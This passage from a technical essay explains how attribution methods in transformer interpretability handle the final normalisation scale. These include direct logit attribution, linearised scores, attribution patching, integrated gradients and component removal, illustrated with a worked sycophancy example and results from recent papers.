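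The formula contains neither γ nor σ. An appendix derives it by replacing the final norm's derivative with the identity, and lists what this direct score misses, including the responses of later heads and MLPs. According to the appendix, the missing rescaling by the final norm is the mildest of these problems because it is roughly constant across heads at a given step and so doesn't change their ranking within that step.

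That is right about σ but not about γ. The rescaling factor in the appendix is γ divided by the scale, and leaving out γ can reorder components within a single step, as the earlier example with P, Q and R showed. The argument also applies only within a single step. According to the appendix, the factor varies between steps, and the final LOCOS score is an average over steps, so it gives more weight to steps with a large σ.

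The paper checks the direct score for one model, Gemma-3-27B, against a tuned lens, which learns a linear map (plus a constant) from each layer's stream to the final logits. Both versions place the high-scoring heads in layers 35 to 60, and the tuned lens adds two heads from layer 11. The learned map can absorb γ, which never changes, but only an average of 1/σ, because the same map applies to every token. The check is therefore informative about γ and later layers, but gives little information about the averaging problem.

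The strongest evidence for LOCOS comes from disabling heads in groups. For each selected head, the researchers replaced the query vector, which determines where the head attends, with a fixed average, so the head's attention no longer depended on the question. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on 800 new examples.

| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
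|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by the best earlier method | 0.292 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling fifty LOCOS heads was enough to bring it close to zero in five of the six models tested, and to about 0.1 in the sixth. To test whether removing any heads that raise the answer's logit would have the same effect, the researchers disabled heads whose support for the answer came mainly from outside the planted fact. Performance stayed near its normal level. A projection can therefore find an important group of heads even when it leaves out the scale.

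The order within the group is less certain. The paper compares LOCOS with activation patching, which copies a head's output from a normal run into a run without the planted fact and measures how much the gap between the correct answer and its strongest competitor changes. The two methods' top ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. This is still well above chance, since two random sets of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would share about 0.1 on average.

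The final norm is only one possible reason for this. Patching also lets every later layer respond, and it scores the difference between two answers, whereas LOCOS scores a single answer. The paper recommends treating its top heads as important collectively, not individually. The same caution applies to a frozen-scale ranking of sycophancy heads. If the model stops agreeing with the user when the top twenty heads are disabled together, that supports the claim that the set matters, but it doesn't show that the first-ranked head matters more than the tenth.

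Patching needs an extra run of the model for every head and every example, so in this comparison it took roughly a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS. Projections are therefore likely to remain the first pass in large models, with patching reserved for the heads they identify.

### Why other attribution methods freeze it too

DLA stops at the final stream. Other methods continue backwards through the network and freeze the norms for the same reason, to preserve the total.

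Relevance propagation starts with the score of an answer and passes it back layer by layer to the input tokens. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) explain in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that these methods redistribute a conserved score by fixed rules for each kind of layer. The difficulty with a normalisation layer is finding a rule that conserves the score. The natural candidate, multiplying each input by its derivative, fails because it gives the sensitivities that sum to zero, so all of L would vanish at the first step back from the output.

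A common rule avoids this by treating σ as a constant. With RMSNorm, entry j's share of the score is then uⱼxⱼ/σ both before and after the norm. In code, the researcher excludes σ from differentiation and runs one backward pass. This gives the gradient u/σ at the final stream, and its dot product with each component is that component's DLA.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, apply the idea throughout a model. They replace the MLP layers with many learned features and draw a weighted edge from each active feature to the later features and answer logits it influences. The calculation freezes the attention patterns and the denominators of all the norms at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is then the sum of the edges leading into it, plus terms for biases and for what the features fail to capture. The graph therefore has no edges for influence that acts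 through a change in σ. A feature that made a sycophantic answer less likely only by lengthening the residual stream vector would have no edge to that answer.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* builds a similar graph without learned features. Its method starts from a DLA score that includes both γ and the frozen scale, then passes that credit back through the attention heads and MLPs while holding their selections at the values from the original run. The paper tests this method on the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with "Mary", and on matched control prompts without that task. In layers 2 to 6, components that earlier patching experiments had tied to the task were among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. Components in layer 0 received high credit on both kinds of prompt.

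An additive account has to divide all of L among the components, including the parts that would be there for any prompt. So a component near the top of a frozen-scale list may contribute a lot to a sycophantic answer even if its contribution doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

### Models that normalise each block's output

Some models need another frozen scale because they normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Gemma 2 applies a separate RMSNorm to the output of each attention and MLP block, according to its code in MaxText, Google's library for training language models. Gemma 3 does the same, with four norms in every layer according to Forgather, and OLMo 2 also normalises the outputs of its blocks.

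For an MLP layer as a whole this makes no difference, provided the researcher records its output after the norm. For attention heads it does, because the norm acts on their sum. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the outputs of the heads in one layer, a their sum, γ_b the weights of the block's norm, and τ the scale by which it divides a. The layer adds γ_b ⊙ a/τ to the stream. Freezing τ as well as σ gives each head the score

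DLA(h) = u·(γ_b ⊙ h) / (τσ)

and the scores of the heads add up to the score of the layer, by the same argument as before. If the researcher leaves out γ_b and τ, they add up to something else.

This mistake can change the ranking even on a single prompt. The final σ is the same for every component, whereas each layer has its own τ. Consider two heads in different layers of a model whose block weights are all 1:

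| Head | Projection u·h | τ of its layer | Projection of what reaches the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, in layer 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| K, in layer 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

K contributes four times as much as J, although a comparison of raw outputs would put J's contribution at five times K's. Heads within one layer share the factor τ, but γ_b can still change their ranking, just as γ can at the final norm.

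LOCOS may have this problem. Its formula projects the raw output of a head, and the paper describes it as applying to any transformer with the usual attention parts. Its notes on adapting the method to different architectures cover value vectors shared between heads and norms on queries and keys, but not norms on block outputs. Three of its six models are from the Qwen3 family, which has no norms on block outputs, and in those models the highest-scoring groups of heads all lie in the last quarter of the layers. The other three are from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families, which do have these norms. In Gemma-3-12B, the top groups range from the first layer to the last, and several heads in the first layer score highly although patching does not single them out.

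The paper suggests that later layers may cancel what these early heads add, or that other heads may compensate when patching changes only one head. A missing τ would be a third explanation, because the raw projections overstate what those heads contribute if the first layer's block norm greatly shrinks its output. Recomputing the scores with each layer's γ_b and τ would test this and take little compute.

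Researchers need to know where their library records a head's output. TransformerLens computes it by multiplying the head's internal result by its slice of the output matrix, before any norm on the attention block's output. The documentation describes the product as the head's contribution to the residual stream, but that isn't true for Gemma 2, which applies such a norm before adding the block's output to the stream.

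In TransformerLens' new TransformerBridge interface, hook_attn_out records the output of a whole attention layer. The *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* defines this as the attention module's output before a later norm, but the code that adapts a particular model can redirect the hook to that norm's output, ln1_post. Two models loaded through the same interface could therefore return different quantities for hook_attn_out.

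Comparing the sum of the scores with the model's actual L normally exposes the problem, but one option in TransformerLens makes this check ineffective. When a researcher requests the heads plus a remainder, the library calculates the remainder by subtracting the recorded head outputs from the final stream. The total then matches even if the head outputs are wrong, because the remainder absorbs the error. The check works only if the sum uses separately recorded outputs for the MLP layers and the embedding.

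## Linearising the norm

DLA leaves out a component's effect on σ. Linearising the norm, which means replacing it with its first-order approximation at the observed residual stream x, accounts for this effect for small changes.

### How the norm responds to a small change

Add a small vector δ to x in a model with RMSNorm. Leaving out ε, σ² is x·x/d, so its new value is (x·x + 2x·δ + δ·δ)/d. The last term is negligible for small δ, and σ therefore grows by the fraction (x·δ)/(x·x). The normalised vector x/σ gains δ/σ from the addition and shrinks by that same fraction because its divisor has grown:

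change in x/σ ≈ δ/σ − (x/σ) × (x·δ)/(x·x)

The matrix that turns δ into this change is the norm's Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every output entry with respect to every input entry:

J = (1/σ) × (I − x xᵀ/(x·x))

Here I is the identity matrix, and x xᵀ contains the products of all pairs of entries of x. The second term projects δ onto x, so the Jacobian removes the part of δ that lies along x and divides the rest by σ. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses the same formula to explain how normalisation counteracts the growth of small perturbations inside a network. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the exact version with γ and ε.

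LayerNorm removes a second direction, because subtracting the mean cancels any change that is the same in all d entries. If x̃ is x minus its mean and **1** is a vector of ones, then

J = (1/σ) × (I − **1** **1**ᵀ/d − x̃ x̃ᵀ/(x̃·x̃))

*KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the two removed directions are at right angles, which follows from the entries of x̃ summing to zero.

### From frozen to linearised scores

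Applying the Jacobian to a component c and projecting the result on u gives the component's linearised score:

linearised(c) = u·c/σ − (u·x/σ) × (x·c)/(x·x)

The first term is the DLA score and u·x/σ is L, so

linearised(c) = DLA(c) − L × (x·c)/(x·x)

The fraction is the component's share of the squared length of the stream. It divides the cross term between each pair of components equally, a choice that arithmetic alone left open. The shares add up to 1, although a single share can be negative or exceed 1. For LayerNorm, the same relation holds with x̃ in place of x. If TransformerLens has centred the writing weights, x is already centred.

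Applied to the running example, where L is 6 and x·x is 100, the relation gives:

| Component | Share of squared length | Frozen score (DLA) | L × share | Linearised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.24 | 4 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| Late MLP M | 0.74 | 3 | 4.44 | −1.44 |
| Embedding E | 0.14 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Head B | −0.12 | −2 | −0.72 | −1.28 |
| Sum | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The late MLP's contribution changes from the second-largest in favour of the user's answer to the largest against it, exceeding that of a head that only pushes towards the correct answer.

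The reason is that L depends only on the direction of the stream. M's vector (3, 7, 0, 0) is the sum of two parts. The part along x, 0.74 × (6, 8, 0, 0) = (4.44, 5.92, 0, 0), lengthens the stream without turning it, so it doesn't affect L. The remainder, (−1.44, 1.08, 0, 0), affects L because it turns the stream away from the answer direction.

Increasing M's output by 10% changes the stream to (6.3, 8.7, 0, 0) and lowers L from 6 to 5.87, a change of −0.135. The linearised score predicts −0.144, which has the correct sign, while the frozen score predicts +0.3.

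Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The frozen score is M's contribution when L is split into a sum over components, while the linearised score is the effect on L of making M slightly larger. A researcher who wants to reduce sycophancy by turning a component down a little needs the linearised score.

### Why the scores sum to zero

The total follows from the relation above, since the frozen scores sum to L and the shares sum to 1. It also follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, because rescaling x leaves L unchanged.

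Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove this result in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* to explain a problem in training. With a final norm, a model can't reduce its loss just by lengthening its last hidden state. When they removed the final norm from small models without replacing it, the logits grew rapidly.

Their proof covers any differentiable loss, so linearised scores sum to zero for a probability or a logit after Gemma's cap, as well as for a logit difference. Linearising is therefore more flexible than DLA, which only works for outputs that are linear in the normalised stream. If an answer has several spellings, for example, the derivative of their combined score automatically weights each spelling by its share of their total probability.

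Because of the constant ε, the sum is only approximately zero. According to *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), the sum after a LayerNorm is the original total multiplied by 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the stream's entries. This factor equals ε/σ², and it also applies to RMSNorm. With ε at 0.00001, a typical value, the scores in the example would sum to 0.0000024.

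LayerNorm's bias β doesn't change the result either, since it adds a constant to the output and its derivative with respect to x is zero. Biases inside the network, however, are terms of x, so leaving them out of the list would generally make the total non-zero.

### When linearising changes the ranking

The correction is L times the component's share, so when the model is undecided (L = 0), the frozen and linearised scores are identical for every component. The scores differ most when the model strongly favours one answer, especially for components that make up a large part of the stream. A component at right angles to x keeps its frozen score whatever L is.

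Two components swap ranks when L times the gap between their shares exceeds the gap between their frozen scores. In the example, M's frozen score is 2 higher than E's, but its share is 0.6 higher, which lowers its score by 3.6 relative to E's. With the same frozen scores and shares, M would have stayed ahead of E for any L below about 3.3.

Llama-3.1-8B has more than a thousand components, so the average share is about 0.1%. Suppose L is 6 and a head with an average share has a frozen score of 0.5. Linearising lowers that score by only 0.006. It lowers the score of an MLP layer with a 10% share by 0.6, enough to turn a clearly positive score negative. Linearising is therefore likely to change how large MLP layers rank against heads more than how the leading heads rank against each other, unless some heads write unusually long vectors.

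The sign of the correction depends on which answer the model favours. If the user offers no opinion and the model favours the correct answer, L is negative, and linearising raises the attribution of a component with a positive share instead of lowering it. A layer that writes the same vector in both runs can therefore appear to support the user's answer in one run and oppose it in the other.

### Gradient × input, with and without the scale

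Researchers rarely write out the Jacobian. One backward pass from L gives the gradient of L at the final stream, and each component's linearised score is its dot product with that gradient. In the example, the gradient is (0.64, −0.48, 0, 0). This method is called gradient × input. If the code differentiates through the norm in the ordinary way, the scores also sum to zero.

The same method becomes DLA if we treat σ as a constant when differentiating, as relevance propagation does. *Transforming Rank* (2026) calls this operation detached rescaling. It produces the same output as RMSNorm, but its Jacobian divides by the scale without removing the part along x.

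A paper that reports "gradient-based" scores may therefore have used either version. The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Ali and colleagues describe freezing the scale as a locally linear expansion, and Baroni and colleagues write that DLA effectively linearises LayerNorm. Freezing does produce a linear function that matches the norm's output at x, but its slope differs from the norm's slope there. If a paper doesn't say which version it used, readers can tell from the total over all components, which is L for frozen scores and close to zero for linearised ones.

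### What a baseline run changes

Gradient × input measures each component against nothing. For sycophancy, the more useful comparison is usually with a run in which the user offers no opinion. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a fast approximation to activation patching for such comparisons. Attribution patching estimates the effects of copying each component's output between the runs all at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

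score(c) = gradient in the receiving run · (c in the other run − c in the receiving run)

For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving when patching every head at every position.

The gradient now multiplies a difference, so the scores no longer have to sum to zero. A component that writes the same vector in both runs scores exactly zero, however large that vector is.

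Suppose that in the run without the user's opinion, the example's head A writes nothing and head B writes (−10, 0, 0, 0), while M and E are unchanged. The stream is (−6, 8, 0, 0) and L is −6, so the model favours the correct answer as strongly as it later favours the wrong one. The gradient in this run is (0.64, 0.48, 0, 0). Considering only the final norm, the scores for copying in each head's output from the run with the opinion are:

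| Component | Change in its output | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Actual effect when copied alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 2.56 | 3.48 | 3.57 |
| Head B | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 5.12 | 8.81 | 8.43 |
| M and E | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

M, whose sign depended on how the norm was treated, has dropped out. Head B has the largest score. It pushes towards the correct answer in both runs, but much less in the run where the user gives an opinion.

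The attribution patching scores sum to 7.68, whereas L actually rises by 12. In general, if the subscript 0 marks the receiving run and 1 the other run, the sum is

(σ₁/σ₀) × (L₁ − L₀ cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the two streams. This is close to L₁ − L₀ when the streams have similar lengths and directions. Here they have the same length, but cos φ is only 0.28. The slope in the first dimension is 0.64 at both ends of the change and 1.25 halfway, where the model is undecided, so a gradient from either end gives too low a total.

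Using only four dimensions exaggerates this error. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and an answer direction of length 1, L could be as high as 64, so moving it from −6 to 6 requires only a small change in the stream's direction. The final norm would then cause a large error only if the user's opinion also changed much of the rest of the stream.

Nanda found that in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary", attribution patching approximated activation patching well for the outputs of heads and most layers, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda explains that, because of LayerNorm, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the stream. In the extreme case of replacing x with −x, L flips from 6 to −6, but the gradient gives an estimated effect of zero because the change lies entirely along x. The final norm is only one source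 of error, and Baroni and colleagues found that the approximation was no better in GPT-2 models without normalisation.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a reliability score to flag suspect estimates, then corrects them with a second-order term that accounts for the change in slope. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error by up to 82%. In the example, applying the second-order term at the final norm brings head A's score from 2.56 to within 0.1 of its actual effect.

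σ can also be frozen when there is a baseline. *RelP* (2025) uses attribution patching's formula but treats σ as a constant in the backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adopts the method and also freezes the attention patterns. At the final norm, the scores become u·(c₁ − c₀)/σ₀, which is 4 for head A and 8 for head B. They sum to the full change of 12 because σ is 5 in both runs. If σ differed between the runs, the scores would omit the change in L that came from σ.

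### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the observed input, rather than using the gradient at one point. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The scores must add up to the change in the output, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise. Between the two runs above, the average slope in the first dimension is 1, so head A gets 4 and head B gets 8, for a total of 12.

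Averaging the gradient also helps in whole networks. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding the connections responsible for a behaviour. On a benchmark that scores how well the selected connections preserve the model's performance, attribution patching averaged 0.93 across tasks and models, while a version that averaged gradients between two inputs reached 1.56.

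With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients has the zero-sum problem again. Every point on the line from zero to x has the same direction, so L is the same apart from the effect of ε. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that for LayerNorm the total approaches zero as ε does, for any fixed number of steps, and uses 50 steps in practice. In the four-dimensional example, 50 equal steps ending at x would give a total of about 0.007 instead of 6. Each component's score would be about 4.5 times its linearised score, so the ranking would not change.

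Taking more steps doesn't solve the problem satisfactorily. Almost all of the rise in L occurs within the first thousandth or so of the path, where ε is comparable to the mean square of the stream's entries. An exact calculation with ε at 0.00001 does give a total of 6, but it assigns about 22 to head A and −7 to M. The size of these scores depends on ε, which the designers added to prevent division by zero. A real run without the user's opinion is a far better baseline.

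### Can scores that sum to zero explain an answer?

Linearised scores violate conservation, Ali and colleagues' term for the common requirement that scores add up to the output. Mehri and colleagues also think the negative gradient signals that pass through LayerNorm's denominator are counterproductive.

Experiments support this objection. Ali and colleagues started with texts in which every word was blank, restored the words in order of their attribution scores, and measured how quickly the model's confidence in the correct class rose. On a set of film reviews, ordinary gradient × input scored 0.847 out of 1, and freezing the scale of every LayerNorm raised this to 0.907. Freezing helped on all nine datasets, including two that didn't contain text.

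Edin and colleagues found a less uniform benefit from freezing the scale. They combined it with two other changes to the gradient, then removed one change at a time. For Llama-3.2-1B on yes/no questions, restoring the gradient through the scale cut the score for removing important words from 0.69 to 0.36. For Qwen-2.5-3B, restoring it improved that score on five of six datasets but worsened a second measure, based on keeping only the important words, on five of six.

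These tests rank input words and alter every norm in the network, so they provide only indirect evidence about ranking components at the final norm. They also remove or restore whole words, and a local slope predicts the effects of such large changes poorly. The tests show that freezing often gives a better ordering for large interventions.

Linearised scores can be defended as measures of sensitivity, and sensitivities need not add up to the output. When a component shrinks, the norm amplifies the others, and Edin and colleagues argue that ordinary gradients therefore underestimate the component's importance. But that amplification does happen in the model. Ignoring this effect gives the wrong prediction of how a small reduction in one component would change the sycophantic answer, as it did when M grew by 10%. Edin and colleagues make a related point about attention, saying that the right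 gradient depends on the researcher's causal question.

The defence doesn't justify reading linearised scores as shares of responsibility. Head A's score of 2.56 is 43% of 6, but we can't conclude that head A accounts for 43% of L, because the scores of all the components sum to zero. A low score can also mislead. If a single component supplied the entire stream, its linearised score would be zero because making it slightly longer or shorter wouldn't change L, yet without it the model would have no basis for preferring either answer.

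## Removing a component and recomputing the norm

Linearised scores predict the effect of a small change in a component, but they can be very inaccurate when the component is removed. The direct effect of removal is the drop in L when a researcher subtracts the component from the final stream and recomputes the norm. It differs from DLA by a term with an exact formula.

### The exact relation

Let σ′ be the scale after the removal of c. The numerator falls from u·x to u·x − u·c. Since u·x is σ × L and u·c is σ × DLA(c), the new logit difference is

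L(x − c) = (L − DLA(c)) × σ/σ′

Now write σ/σ′ as 1 + δ, so that δ is positive when the removal shrinks the scale. Subtracting the new value from L gives

direct effect(c) = DLA(c) + δ × (DLA(c) − L)

The second term is what the norm does to everything else. The remaining components have a combined DLA of L − DLA(c), and the new scale multiplies that remainder by 1 + δ. For the running example, where L is 6 and σ is 5, the relation gives:

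| Component | DLA | Scale after removal, σ′ | δ | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 4.12 | 0.21 | 3.57 |
| Embedding E | 1 | 4.30 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Head B | −2 | 5.66 | −0.12 | −1.07 |
| Late MLP M | 3 | 1.58 | 2.16 | −3.49 |
| Sum | 6 | | | −0.80 |

Removing M changes the stream from (6, 8, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 0, 0). The numerator halves, but the scale falls by 68%, so L rises from 6 to 9.49. The odds in favour of the user's answer go from about 400 to 1 to about 13,000 to 1. In general, when L is positive, removing a component lowers L only if its share of L is larger than the fraction by which the scale falls. Head A easily meets this condition, since it contributes 67% of L and removing it reduces the scale by 18%. E meets it narrowly, with 17% of L and a 14% fall in the scale.

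The direct effects add up to −0.80, which is neither L nor zero. Each comes from a separate removal with its own divisor, so their sum need not equal any particular quantity. They also don't predict the effect of removing components together. The effects of A and M nearly cancel, but removing both leaves (−1, 1, 0, 0) and lowers L by 13.07.

For a small component, δ is close to its share of the stream's squared length, and the direct effect is close to the linearised score. M is too large for that approximation. Its linearised score of −1.44 has the same sign as its direct effect but is less than half the size.

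The exact calculation is cheap. Leaving out ε,

d·σ′² = x·x − 2(x·c) + c·c

so a researcher who has already stored the component outputs for DLA needs only two more dot products per component, and no further run of the model. With LayerNorm, x and c in this formula are the vectors after subtracting their means.

Two components with the same δ always keep their DLA order. But σ′ depends on which component is removed, so the ranking is reliable only if the components' values of δ are similar, or small compared with the gaps between their scores.

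### What the frozen score still gets right

DLA gives the wrong sign for the effect of removing M, but it correctly predicts whether removing a component directly from the final stream flips the answer. Both scales are positive, so L(x − c) has the same sign as L − DLA(c). If the model sides with the user, the removal therefore flips the answer exactly when the component's DLA is greater than L. The value of σ′ affects only how strongly the model then prefers one answer to the other.

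The same criterion works for sets of components because their DLA scores add up. In the example, no single component has a DLA above 6, so no single removal can flip the answer. A and M have a combined DLA of 7, and removing both changes L to −7.07. The frozen calculation gives −1, which has the right sign but greatly underestimates the model's new confidence.

Removing components in order of DLA until their total DLA exceeds L therefore finds the smallest set whose direct removal flips an answer. Ranking by direct effect can fail to find this set. It would put A and E first, but removing both leaves L at 1.41, so the model still sides with the user. M belongs to the smallest set that flips the answer, even though removing M alone makes the model more confident in the user's answer.

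A component with no projection on u has a DLA of zero, and removing it multiplies L by σ/σ′. This can make the model more or less confident, but it can't change which of the two answers has the higher logit. For example, removing the part of M in the second dimension, (0, 7, 0, 0), raises L to 9.86.

The criterion compares two answers at a time. In a four-option question, the removed vector might also have been lowering the logit of a third option, so removing it could raise that option above both. The criterion also assumes that the removal doesn't change the outputs of later layers. Gemma's cap on the logits doesn't affect the comparison, since it preserves their order.

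An output bias breaks the criterion, because the result then depends on σ′ as well as on DLA. LayerNorm's β, for example, can add a constant k to the difference between the two logits, and the norm doesn't rescale k. The model then gives the user's answer when L + k is positive. If k is −7, the full difference in the example is 6 − 7 = −1, so the model gives the correct answer. Removing (0, 7, 0, 0), which has a DLA of zero, raises L to 9.86 and the full difference to 2.86, which switches the model to the user's answer.

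### How large the gap is in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues measured the difference between DLA and the direct effect in three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, one with ordinary fine-tuning, and one fine-tuned while the researchers replaced its norms with fixed linear maps. They scored all the attention heads on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection. They calculated the error as the average absolute difference between DLA and the direct effect, divided by the average absolute direct effect.

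| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Fine-tuned without normalisation | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero in the last row follows from the algebra. If the model always divides by the same constant, δ is zero for every component, and DLA equals the direct effect. The other two intervals overlap so much that we can't conclude that ordinary fine-tuning made DLA worse.

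The researchers averaged the errors and the direct effects separately because they found no consistent proportional relationship between them. The two are not consistently proportional because the error is |δ| × |DLA − output|, where the output is the quantity the researcher is splitting. A head with a DLA close to zero can therefore still have a sizeable error if the output is large.

This matters for sycophancy because Baroni and colleagues scored the logit of the single correct next token. Suppose that the user's answer has a logit of 20 and the correct answer has a logit of 16. A head adds 0.5 to the first and nothing to the second, and removing it gives a δ of 0.02. For the single logit, the direct effect is

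0.5 + 0.02 × (0.5 − 20) = 0.11

so DLA overstates the effect more than fourfold. For the logit difference of 4, it is

0.5 + 0.02 × (0.5 − 4) = 0.43

and DLA is only 16% too high.

The average error could therefore be well below 49% for logit differences, but Baroni and colleagues didn't measure it. The error might not be lower for every head. If the head added 0.5 to both logits, its DLA for the difference would be zero and its direct effect −0.08, so the entire effect would come from the change in scale.

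The paper doesn't compare rankings, so we can't tell from the 49% how often DLA puts heads in the wrong order. The figure also leaves out MLP layers, whose errors are probably larger. But a typical head in Llama-3.1-8B probably makes up less of the stream than one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, so its δ is probably smaller.

### Taking the norm out of the model

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is exact in a norm-free model, but the model performs somewhat worse. On OpenWebText, the collection used for fine-tuning, Baroni and colleagues' norm-free models had a loss 0.01 to 0.07 higher than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. The procedure used up to about 1% as much data as the original training, and it sometimes failed when gradients grew out of control.

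The average loss also hides rare failures. On the unfiltered Pile, the norm-free GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although their medians were 1.09 and 1.01. The difference in means came from a few sequences on which the norm-free model was extremely overconfident. In a norm-free model, a residual stream vector ten times as long produces logit differences ten times as large.

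The paper's first version concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The version presented at ICLR 2026, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that normalisation isn't essential for comparable performance in these models. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because all of it comes from GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues write in their account of the project that they started on the Pythia models but ran out of time.

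Kanavalau and colleagues proposed a smoother procedure in 2026. Each norm's output becomes a mixture of the ordinary normalised vector and a fixed rescaling of the input:

output = g × normalised vector + (1 − g) × fixed rescaling

The gate g falls gradually from 1 to 0 in all the chosen norms at once. After that, the model no longer computes a scale for each token, and the fixed rescaling can be folded into the next layer's weights. In small models trained from scratch on children's stories, replacing only the internal norms raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and replacing the final norm as well raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%.

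They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models for comparison with the earlier procedure. The losses for GPT-2 XL are:

| Version of GPT-2 XL | OpenWebText | Pile | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all norms kept | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| Norms removed one at a time | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |
| Gated removal, final norm kept | 2.514 | 2.530 | 2.384 |
| Gated removal of all norms | 2.531 | 2.650 | 2.400 |

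Gated removal avoided the extreme loss on the Pile even without a final norm. Kanavalau and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the length of the final stream near a fixed target, whereas the target in the earlier procedure varied from batch to batch. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty or the gradual gate prevented the extreme loss.

The version that keeps the final norm was the most stable and provided nearly all of the speedup, which reached 18% in a 30-million-parameter model. Developers who adopt the method for efficiency would therefore probably keep the final norm. Their models would have simpler internal layers, but DLA would have the same problem as before, because σ would still depend on every component.

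Removing the norms also helps less with methods that follow effects through the network. Baroni and colleagues found that it did not improve attribution patching. They patched the residual stream before each layer on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" type, and the norm-free model's improvement over the fine-tuned control averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They attribute the remaining error to other nonlinear parts, such as attention and the MLPs.

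A norm-free model would be a roundabout way to study sycophancy, because its internals are similar but not identical to the original model's, so its exact scores are only a proxy for the original's. Calculating σ′ for each component gives exact direct effects in the model whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing σ. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but little effect on any particular logit. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons (also known as confidence neurons), after the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

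To test how these neurons work, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss. They then repeated this with the final norm's scale frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons it made a substantial difference, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect on loss remained. The entropy neurons are in the last layer, so only the final norm and the unembedding come after them.

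The unembedding has some directions that barely affect any logit. In GPT-2 Small, these are roughly the last dozen of 768, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them. Their output lengthens the stream, which raises σ and shrinks the differences between all the logits. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which shows that the mechanism also works with RMSNorm.

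In one experiment, a 100-token sequence appeared twice, so the model could predict the second copy with high confidence. Preventing one GPT-2 neuron from rising above its average activation on the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented large losses on confident but wrong ones.

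Baroni and colleagues confirmed the role of the norm by removing it. They identified the same three confidence neurons in the original, fine-tuned and norm-free versions of GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages changed the loss in the original version, much less in the fine-tuned version, and not at all in the norm-free version. The norm-free version was also overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The neurons' lost effect may not explain all of that change, and Baroni and colleagues list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question in their ICLR slides.

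DLA gives such a neuron a score near zero. Its direct effect on L is about −δ × L, so the sign depends on which answer the model already prefers. If removing the neuron shrinks the scale by 5%, its direct effect is −0.32 when L is 6 and +0.32 when L is −6. The neuron would appear to reduce sycophancy on prompts where the model prefers the user's answer and increase it on prompts where the model prefers the other answer. Averaging over both kinds of prompt could cancel these effects. A score near zero is therefore reasonable for explaining why the model chose the user's answer, but misleading for explaining how confident the model was in it.

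### The norm's share of self-repair

When researchers remove a head and rerun the network, the output often changes less than the head's direct logit attribution would suggest. Rushing and Nanda call the difference self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and its removal lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Later heads and MLP layers may cause some of it by changing their outputs, but the final norm can cause it even when those outputs stay the same.

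Their derivation leads to the same relation as above. With S for the original scale and S′ for the new one, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's DLA

The first term is usually positive when the logit is positive, because removing a head tends to reduce the residual stream's norm. A head's output often has a positive dot product with the rest of the stream, especially when the head and the other components raise the same token's logit.

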